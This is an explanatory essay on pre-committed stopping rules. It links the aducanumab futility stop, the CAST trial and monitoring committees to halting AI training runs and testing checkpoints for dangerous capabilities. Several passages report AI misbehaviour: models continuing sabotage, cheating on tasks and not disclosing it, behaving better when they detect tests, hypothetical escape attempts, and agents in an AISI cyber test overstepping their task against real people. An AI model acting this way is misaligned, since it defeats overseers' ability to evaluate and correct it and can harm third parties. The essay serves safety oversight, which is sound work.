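Sponsors usually set a looser boundary for harm than for success, so weaker evidence is enough to stop a trial for harm. A *data monitoring committee* (DMC), an independent group that sees the unblinded interim results and advises the sponsor, normally applies both boundaries. In *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), FDA notes that thresholds for harm are usually lower than those for benefit, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026.

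A committee can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it needs to stop for success, partly because the two conclusions serve different purposes. A claim of success has to convince regulators and doctors, and will affect how doctors treat patients for years. Stopping for harm requires only a good reason to spare the next volunteer. If committee members waited until they were as sure of harm as they would need to be of benefit, more people would get hurt.

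Stopping early for apparent harm cannot produce a false claim that the drug works, so it does not use up any of the 2.5% chance of a false positive that the trial is allowed. Suppose a trial can stop halfway, for success if Z reaches 2.96 or for harm if Z falls to −1.96. A drug with no effect would cross the success boundary in about 0.15% of trials and the harm boundary in 2.5%, so the sponsor accepts roughly 16 times as many false alarms about harm as false claims of early success. Some of the drugs abandoned after false alarms would have helped people.

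A numerical boundary for harm also covers only the harms specified in advance. The sponsor can set a limit for deaths or heart attacks, but a committee may see a cluster of liver failures that nobody expected. Decisions to stop for harm therefore rely more on judgement than decisions to stop for success, even in trials with carefully written rules.

### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known case of a futility stop that a company later tried to undo. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. From 2015 Biogen tested it in two Phase III trials with the same design, ENGAGE (1,647 patients) and EMERGE (1,638 patients). People with early Alzheimer's received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 78 weeks. The main outcome was the change in their score on an 18-point scale of memory, thinking and daily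 functioning.

Biogen planned a futility analysis once about half of the patients had had the chance to complete the 78 weeks. It would consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. Statisticians would forecast the remaining results using the average effect across the two trials. This seemed reasonable because the trials were meant to be identical, and an average of two estimates is less noisy than either one.

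The analysis used data from 1,748 patients up to 26 December 2018. Conditional power was below the limit throughout, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both trials.

Patients had continued to attend their visits during those three months. When Biogen analysed all the data it had collected up to the announcement, the two trials gave different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo (a difference of 0.39 points, p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo, which is no real difference. Biogen announced in October 2019 that it would seek approval after all.

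#### Pooling

Averaging the two trials' trends hid the disagreement between them. In a simplified example of how this can happen, two trials are each half finished, with a Z of 1.4 in the first and −0.6 in the second. If each forecast uses only that trial's own trend, conditional power is 51% in the first trial and practically zero in the second. If both forecasts use the average trend, conditional power in the first trial drops to 17%. A sponsor that stops trials with conditional power below 20% would then stop both, although the first had about an even chance of success based on its own results.

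EMERGE was in a similar position, and would not have met the futility criterion if the forecast had used only its own data. Pooling two trials is a sound way to reduce noise when both measure the same effect. Biogen could have made its rule safer by requiring a check that the results were reasonably similar before pooling them.

Even so, the average may have been closer to the drug's true effect. If two identical trials give different results, one explanation is that the drug does little and one trial had a positive result by chance. The pooled forecast was a poor guide to whether EMERGE would reach significance, but that doesn't tell us whether aducanumab helps people.

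#### Incomplete data

The patients in the futility analysis had enrolled early and finished by December 2018, so they were also less likely than later patients to have received the full dose for long. Biogen had at first limited people with a gene variant called APOE ε4, about two-thirds of participants, to a lower maximum dose because they were more prone to brain swelling. In 2017 it raised their maximum to the full 10 mg per kilogram.

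Biogen argued that this explained both the mistaken forecast and the failure of ENGAGE, which had enrolled more of its patients before the change. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen settled on it after seeing the results. Also, patients on the low dose in ENGAGE did slightly better than those on the high dose, which one would not expect if the problem was too little drug. The FDA's statistical reviewer rejected the case for approval.

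A futility rule that forecasts later patients' results from earlier patients' results assumes that the two groups are alike. A change in dose halfway through the trial undermines that assumption. Biogen could have postponed the analysis until enough patients had taken the new dose for the full 78 weeks, or repeated the calculation with the extra three months of data before announcing a stop. E20 now tells sponsors to report both the interim results and the fuller results when a trial stops for success. Comparing the two would also be useful before a futility stop takes effect.

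#### Reversing the stop

Once Biogen had stopped the trials, it could not simply restart them, because patients had gone off treatment and everyone involved knew that the drug had apparently failed. The trials had been due to finish around the start of 2020, so by stopping in March 2019 Biogen saved less than a year of work and lost the complete results that might have settled whether the drug worked.

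Relying on EMERGE alone also raised the risk of a false positive. If a company runs two trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least one of them shows a significant benefit is 4.9%, nearly double the 2.5% for a single trial. The chance that both do is less than 0.1%, so a second trial that agrees with the first adds strong evidence that the drug works.

In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted on whether EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that aducanumab worked. Eight members voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. The FDA approved the drug as Aduhelm anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the measure was amyloid, which aducanumab had reduced in both trials. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to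 confirm that patients benefited.

The drug sold poorly. About 41% of patients on the high dose had shown brain swelling or small bleeds on scans, compared with 10% on placebo, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to people in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would end sales and abandon the confirmatory trial, which could have shown whether the original stop was a mistake. The company attributed the decision to a change in priorities, not to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

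Later evidence makes the EMERGE result somewhat easier to believe. Two other antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in trials that ran to completion. Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, doubts that the benefit of those drugs is large enough to matter to patients. Guth also reviewed 567 Alzheimer's trials and found that ten of the 12 largest ended for futility or lack of efficacy. Given that record, one positive trial out of two is weak evidence, and the advisory committee had good reason to want another trial.

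The case shows that a futility rule can be precise, written in advance and correctly applied, and still give a bad forecast because its assumptions no longer describe the trial. It does not show that sponsors should avoid futility rules, since a drug company that finished every Alzheimer's trial regardless of interim results would have spent a great deal to confirm failures.

### Ending a training run that is failing

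The closest counterpart in AI development is stopping a training run because the model is not learning well enough. Engineers track the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on *held-out* data that the model never sees in training. If the loss is too high, the developer can stop the run and save the rest of the computing budget, just as a sponsor that stops a trial early saves the cost of the remaining patients.

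The forecast comes from *learning-curve extrapolation*. Loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so engineers can fit a curve to the early part of a run and extend it to the end. Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter turned this into a stopping rule in 2015. Their program fitted several types of curve to each unfinished run, estimated the probability that the run would beat the best one so far, and ended it if that probability was below 5%. This estimate is very similar to conditional power, except that the goal is to beat another model instead of reaching statistical significance.

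As with conditional power, the forecast depends on an assumption, here about the shape of the loss curve. In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, for 18,865 steps. Loss fell from 3.81 at step 2,000 to 3.58 at step 4,000. If it had kept falling by that amount with each doubling of steps, it would have ended at about 3.07, but it ended at 3.26. The same method applied to steps 4,000 to 6,250 predicts 3.20, which is much closer.

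A more realistic curve would allow for the gradual flattening and do better. Still, a forecast made a fifth of the way through this run would have been about 6% too optimistic, enough to keep a mediocre run going. Developers of large models can also forecast from a series of smaller runs with the same recipe. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

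#### A rule that halts the run automatically

Tran and Dang tested whether their own training software worked as well as the standard kind by comparing their run with a *reference run*, which used an established program on the same three graphics cards. They measured the model's loss on held-out text every 250 steps. A separate monitoring program automatically halted their run if its loss was more than 5% above the reference at the same step in three consecutive evaluations.

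Requiring three bad results in a row, like using stopping boundaries in a clinical trial, reduces the risk that repeated checks will lead to a stop by chance. The full run had 76 evaluations. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a rule that acted on any single bad result would halt a healthy run about 53% of the time. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare. Errors in successive evaluations of the same model are not fully independent, so the real protection is weaker than this calculation suggests, but still considerable.

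The 5% margin is wide, given that the loss differed by only 0.09% at step 2,000 when Tran and Dang repeated the reference run on different hardware. Normal variation was therefore very unlikely to trigger a halt, but a fault that made the model 3% or 4% worse would have gone unnoticed. Such a difference matters because a final loss 5% above the published target of 3.29 would be about 3.45, which their model had nearly reached a third of the way through training.

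Tran and Dang could run the reference for only 2,000 steps. For the remaining 89% of the schedule, they estimated it by drawing a curve from the last measured point to the published final result. They let comparisons with this curve trigger a warning but never a halt, because a mistake in the curve could stop a good run that had taken days. A separate check could still stop the run if its loss failed to improve on its best value for a set number of evaluations.

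This is a sensible answer to Biogen's problem. The monitor could end the run based on measurements, but any comparison that relied on an assumption about the future went to a person. The monitor also blocked comparisons between results from different numbers of test examples. Biogen's rule had no similar safeguard against combining incompatible results.

However, the rule has hardly been tested. The pretraining run finished without intervention, with a loss slightly better than the published target. In a second stage, Tran and Dang adapted another small model to medical questions, and the monitor issued 146 verdicts without raising an alert. These results suggest that the monitor doesn't stop healthy runs, but they provide no evidence that it would catch a failing one. The researchers could have checked that by deliberately introducing a fault.

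It also wouldn't catch a model that was learning dangerous skills, since such a model could have a low loss. A developer needs different measurements and a separate rule for dangerous skills.

#### When a halt is cheap to reverse

An automatic, binding rule makes more sense for a training run than for a drug trial, because a developer can resume a run from a checkpoint. Tran and Dang's software saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, along with the information needed to resume exactly where it stopped. If the monitor had halted the run by mistake, they could have resumed it and lost at most 500 steps, less than 3% of the schedule, plus the time the cards stood idle.

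Engineers can also use checkpoints to recover a training run that has become unstable. While training PaLM, a large language model from 2022, Google's engineers saw the loss jump on about 20 occasions. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump, skipped a few hundred batches of data and continued.

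## What an evaluation during training can show

Engineers have to load a checkpoint and test it directly to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would sabotage its assigned work.

### Testing a checkpoint

Tests for dangerous ability start from a specific way a model could contribute to serious harm. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's *uplift*.

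Trials with human participants are too slow and expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, so developers rely mostly on automated proxies, such as questions about laboratory problems or exercises in breaking into practice computer systems. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets in advance the scores at which a model may have reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A low score can help rule out the ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. OpenAI therefore also consults experts and commissions outside tests.

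OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company a reason to test models before training ends. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, but one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A developer that tested only finished models would learn too late that a model had needed safeguards during development.

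Tests for misaligned behaviour check what a model does when it has a chance to act against its developer's intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models continue sabotage that is already under way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution because its methods are still in development and cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Developers can run the same kind of test on an RL checkpoint, which can already carry out tasks.

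### When a test is due

The first safety policies tied tests to effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 draft policy called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment when effective compute reached four times its level at the last one. It also required an assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind aimed in the same year to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after three months' worth of such improvements.

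Suppose a new run will end with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. A twofold trigger leads to tests when the run is 20%, 40% and 80% complete. A fourfold trigger leads to a single test at 40%, and a sixfold trigger to one at 60%, so the developer would complete the remaining 60% or 40% of the run without another test.

Newer policies leave more of the timing to the developer. OpenAI's governance framework allows assessments at any point in a model's life and sets no fixed interval. Anthropic's February 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for lighter tests at trigger points. Signatories choose those points, based for instance on time, training compute or stage of development, but must complete a full assessment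 before the model goes on the market.

An interval of several months now covers much more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years.

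Compute has become less useful as a trigger too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same number to define frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models and that the company now recommends 10²⁵.

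A lower threshold would catch more models for now, but it would also go out of date if algorithms keep improving. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but only if the developer knows how much better they are. The developer has to measure the models themselves to find out.

### Perplexity and general scores

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed *perplexity* as a measure that developers could share. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually came next.

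According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a held-out sample of its own code. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct continuation rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

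Perplexity is cheap to measure at any pretraining checkpoint, and it remains informative when models have mastered the older benchmarks. A model is also unlikely to hide its ability by predicting badly, because pretraining corrects bad predictions. The main drawback is that perplexity leaves out RL. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), set the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability:

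| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A developer that relied on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits almost entirely to training after pretraining.

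Developers can also manipulate perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests and has not specified the first limit.

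Anthropic's index is a version of one devised by the research group Epoch AI. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses *item response theory*, a statistical method also used for school exams, to combine many benchmarks into one score. In its usual form, the method assumes that a model of ability *C* will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Statisticians estimate all three from the results of many models. They can then place a new checkpoint on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests.

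An unexpected jump on a general capability index is a good reason to run slower, more specific tests. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months of extra progress. However, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so a five-point trigger may be stricter at some levels than at others. The index would also barely move if a model improved sharply only in virology.

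### Why a result from mid-training can mislead

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not answer requests. If a tester asks it about a laboratory technique, it may write more questions, as if the text were an exam. Its score will then be low even if a different prompt would have produced the correct answer. Testers can reduce the problem by putting worked examples before the question or by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions.

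Engineers usually make the training updates smaller towards the end of pretraining, and performance often improves noticeably when they do. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has not had that improvement, so a fairer test would first put a copy of it through a shortened version of the final phase.

Even a model that follows instructions well may be able to do more with better prompting, tools or further training than it does in a test. This difference is called the *elicitation gap*. Testers may have a few days to find a model's best performance, while users and attackers can keep trying for months. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on the model's ability, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had.

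*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most of them improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in compute could therefore clear a checkpoint that, with better tools alone, would outperform the next one due for testing.

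RL can widen the gap further. A pretraining checkpoint with the same loss as GPT-4o might become a model like GPT-4o or one like o3, depending on later training.

Chance also affects the results. Suppose a checkpoint completes 10 of 50 hacking tasks, or 20%. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and a rise to 34% at the next checkpoint could easily be noise. Trials with people are often even less precise. If 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 40 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to an uplift of about 33 points.

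Rare misbehaviour is even harder to measure. If a model tries to escape its test environment in one of every 10,000 runs, a tester who does 300 runs has a 97% chance of seeing no escape attempt. Over a million runs during RL, the model would try to escape about 100 times.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked. So someone has to check how a model reached a high score before anyone halts a run because of it.

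#### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with RL. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

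The problem had worsened by December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in nearly every case. These figures come from different tests, so they show the trend only roughly.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it normally would, so awareness alone doesn't make a result worthless. Hobbhahn describes stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it.

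Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 of 100 runs and always behaves well when it does. If all 100 runs are clean, only five of them show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those five are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 45% when the model suspects nothing. With 100 clean runs of that kind, the limit would be about 3%.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or implausible responses from tools may give a test away, so testers can make their scenarios more convincing. They can also compare the results with records of ordinary work. If awareness grows during RL, as Hobbhahn's figures suggest, early checkpoints may give more trustworthy results than later ones, although they are less capable. Testers therefore have reason to keep the early results and look closely at any misbehaviour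 that later disappears.

### Forecasting the finished model

Developers can forecast a finished model's loss well from smaller runs, but its abilities are harder to predict. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models to predict the results of two larger models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models used about 1% of the larger models' computing power. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. Errors were larger on tests where scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next.

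Results like these may be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, it improved irregularly, jumped suddenly or got worse as the models improved at predicting text.

Long tasks can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, a model with 90% accuracy per step completes it 12% of the time. At 95% accuracy it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A forecast of per-step accuracy that is off by a few percentage points can lead to a badly wrong estimate of whether the model can complete a cyberattack that depends on many steps in a row.

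Some evidence suggests that developers can also forecast the course of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour) and predicted the second half closely. They treated differences of up to two percentage points in the predicted ceiling as noise. But they forecast success on held-out problems similar to those in training, not new abilities the model might pick up.

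An error of two points is harmless if the forecast is far below a capability threshold, but it could change the decision if the forecast is close to it. Most published forecasts are of ordinary benchmarks, so there is much less evidence about how well anyone can forecast dangerous abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had so far predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

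### When the measurement improves and the outcome does not

Drug developers often rely on *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure is a surrogate for heart attacks, because a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure but may take years to show that it prevents heart attacks. A test score during training is a surrogate too, because AI developers care about a model's score on virology questions only as a sign of what the model could help someone do.

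The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began enrolling patients in 1987 to test that belief.

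Patients first tried the drugs without blinding, and they entered the main part of the trial only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in all of these patients before random assignment.

In April 1989 the trial stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on them died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but ended in 1991 after that drug also caused excess deaths early in treatment.

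The extra beats were a warning sign in untreated patients, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. The drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, which could trigger fatal rhythms in damaged muscle. A measurement can therefore predict an outcome well without showing whether a treatment that changes the measurement will improve the outcome.

Amyloid has been a less dangerous but still unreliable surrogate in Alzheimer's disease. Aducanumab cleared it in both of Biogen's trials, but patients did better than those on placebo in only one. Nor could anyone have told from brain scans alone which of two other antibodies, lecanemab and gantenerumab, would succeed. In an 18-month trial, lecanemab reduced amyloid by 59 units more than placebo on a standard scale for brain scans, and patients declined by 0.45 points less on the 18-point scale used in Biogen's trials. Gantenerumab reduced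 amyloid by 66 and 56 units in two 27-month trials, but patients declined by only 0.31 and 0.19 points less, differences small enough to be due to chance.

AI developers could make the mistake behind CAST if they trained a model until it stopped misbehaving in tests. The training might make the model safer, or just better at spotting tests. Test scores would improve either way, because Hobbhahn found that more awareness of being tested leads to less misbehaviour. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and by looking for the same behaviour in ordinary use.

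A limit on perplexity could fail in a similar way. Lower loss has accompanied greater ability while developers were free to improve both. Kaplan warns that a limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into RL, which would raise ability without lowering the loss and might be more dangerous.

Medical researchers validate a surrogate by checking, over many trials, whether treatments that improve it also improve the real outcome. AI developers could compare test results from checkpoints with what the finished models later did in internal use. That evidence will build up slowly, because each company trains few frontier models and keeps changing its methods. Until there is more of it, developers should give more weight to a test that finds misbehaviour than to one that finds none.

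### Harm before the result is in

A test at the end of a training stage cannot prevent harm during that stage. If a model breaks into an outside computer system halfway through an RL run, a test at the next checkpoint will at best help explain the break-in. Developers therefore have to contain and monitor the model while it trains. OpenAI's 30-minute alarm rule is one such measure, and the company also has automated agents look for misbehaviour.

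Testing can also cause harm. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

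## Writing stopping criteria before the run begins

A *stopping criterion* is a condition, written down before a trial or training run begins, under which the sponsor or developer will halt it. Binding oneself in this way is called *pre-commitment*. Without it, a developer can test every checkpoint and still never halt, because someone has to decide during the run which results are bad enough, often with a launch date approaching.

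### Does the argument for pre-commitment hold?

The argument has four premises. People judge a project less well when they are under pressure to continue it. They can foresee that pressure. They can say in advance which results should make them stop. If they ignore the criteria they wrote, other people will notice or they will face consequences.

There is good evidence from medicine that people judge results too generously when they can choose the standard afterwards. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. The most obvious change was that researchers had started to register their main outcome publicly before the trial. Other things in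 medicine changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but a drop this large is hard to put down to chance.

People who decide late know more, so pre-commitment makes sense only if pressure distorts their judgement by more than the extra information improves it. But a rule written in advance can still use some of that information, because it can refer to results that don't exist yet. For example, "halt if the score passes 50%" uses the newest evidence available and only prevents people from choosing the 50% after they have seen the score.

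Developers can easily foresee the pressure to continue a training run. Rivals release models, customers wait for products, and by the middle of a run most of the money may be spent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that safety work can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities. It also describes a future in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, and it prepared by loosening its own rule. Developers who foresee the pressure therefore don't always commit in advance to resisting it.

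The hardest step for AI developers is stating the rule in advance. Sponsors of heart trials have no comparable problem because they can count deaths. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

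This is a serious weakness, but it mostly concerns where the dangerous level lies. A developer that can't identify that level can still write down what it will do if the tests are inconclusive.

The remaining premise is that breaking a rule is visible or has consequences. Sponsors generally register a trial's outcomes in a public database before enrolling patients, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring that they were new.

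The team wrote to the journals to correct the record on 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and rejected or ignored the rest. Registration made the switching detectable, but somebody still had to look for it, and finding it often had no consequences. Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, so not every switch was dishonest, but the problem was that readers weren't told about the changes.

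Outsiders can check much less of what AI developers do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and run some tests without basic prompting techniques that could have raised the scores, according to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but outsiders could not easily have found them.

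The legal penalty is small as well. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, which is 1% of even an outdated $100 million estimate for training ChatGPT. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Damage to a company's reputation may be a bigger deterrent. After Anthropic changed its policy, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some decided that such promises from any AI company were worthless.

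Pressure is therefore a strong argument for pre-commitment, while the other two points are weaker. AI developers can strengthen both by writing more precise criteria and letting outsiders check them.

### What a usable criterion contains

A criterion needs six parts. The table gives a hypothetical example of each part for a trial protocol, with an equivalent for a training run.

| Part | Drug trial | Training run |
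|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Deaths from any cause | Share of 200 hacking tasks completed, with stated tools and number of attempts |
| Threshold and safety margin | More deaths than on placebo, with Z beyond 1.96 | Halt if the top of the margin of error reaches 50% |
| Test date | When half the patients have completed a year | After every tenth of the planned RL computing |
| Action | Stop giving the drug and follow up all patients | Stop training, store the checkpoint, restrict access to it |
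| Decision-maker | The sponsor's chief medical officer, advised by the data monitoring committee | A named executive outside the training team |
| Rule for changing it | Dated amendment before anyone at the sponsor sees unblinded data | Dated amendment before the run begins |

Real criteria often lack some of these parts. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines one "Critical" level of AI self-improvement as a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is unusually precise, but the pace has to last for "several months" before the criterion applies. If that means three months, the developer will have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate before it has to halt. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also gives a leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, but doesn't specify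 a score for it.

It is also less clear than it looks who makes the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reviews test results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision and, Stelling and colleagues note, can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

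OpenAI's 30-minute alarm rule comes closest to a complete criterion because it specifies a trigger, a time limit and an action. But it covers misbehaviour in progress, so a developer needs a different rule for a model that is gradually becoming too capable.

### A rule for a rising test score

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% and tests a model on the 200 hacking tasks at evenly spaced checkpoints during RL. The first three checkpoints score 22%, 30% and 38%. Should training continue to the fourth?

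A cautious rule compares the threshold with the top of the plausible range instead of the score itself. For a score *q* on *n* tasks, a 95% upper bound is roughly

*q* + 1.645 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

For the latest score this is 0.38 + 1.645 × 0.034, or about 44%. That is below 50%, so training can continue under a rule based on the current score.

A rule based on projection instead uses the predicted score at the next checkpoint. The score has risen by eight points each time, so the next should be about 46%, with an upper bound of about 52%. The upper bound is above the threshold, so the developer has to stop now.

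| Checkpoint | Score | Upper bound | Projected next score | Its upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 27% | | |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 38% | 44% | 46% | 52% |

If the forecast is right, the rule based on the current score will halt the run at the next checkpoint anyway, because a measured 46% has the same upper bound as a projected 46%. Projecting lets the developer stop one interval earlier, before it has created a model that may be over the threshold. This matters when the model could do damage during training or someone could steal the checkpoint.

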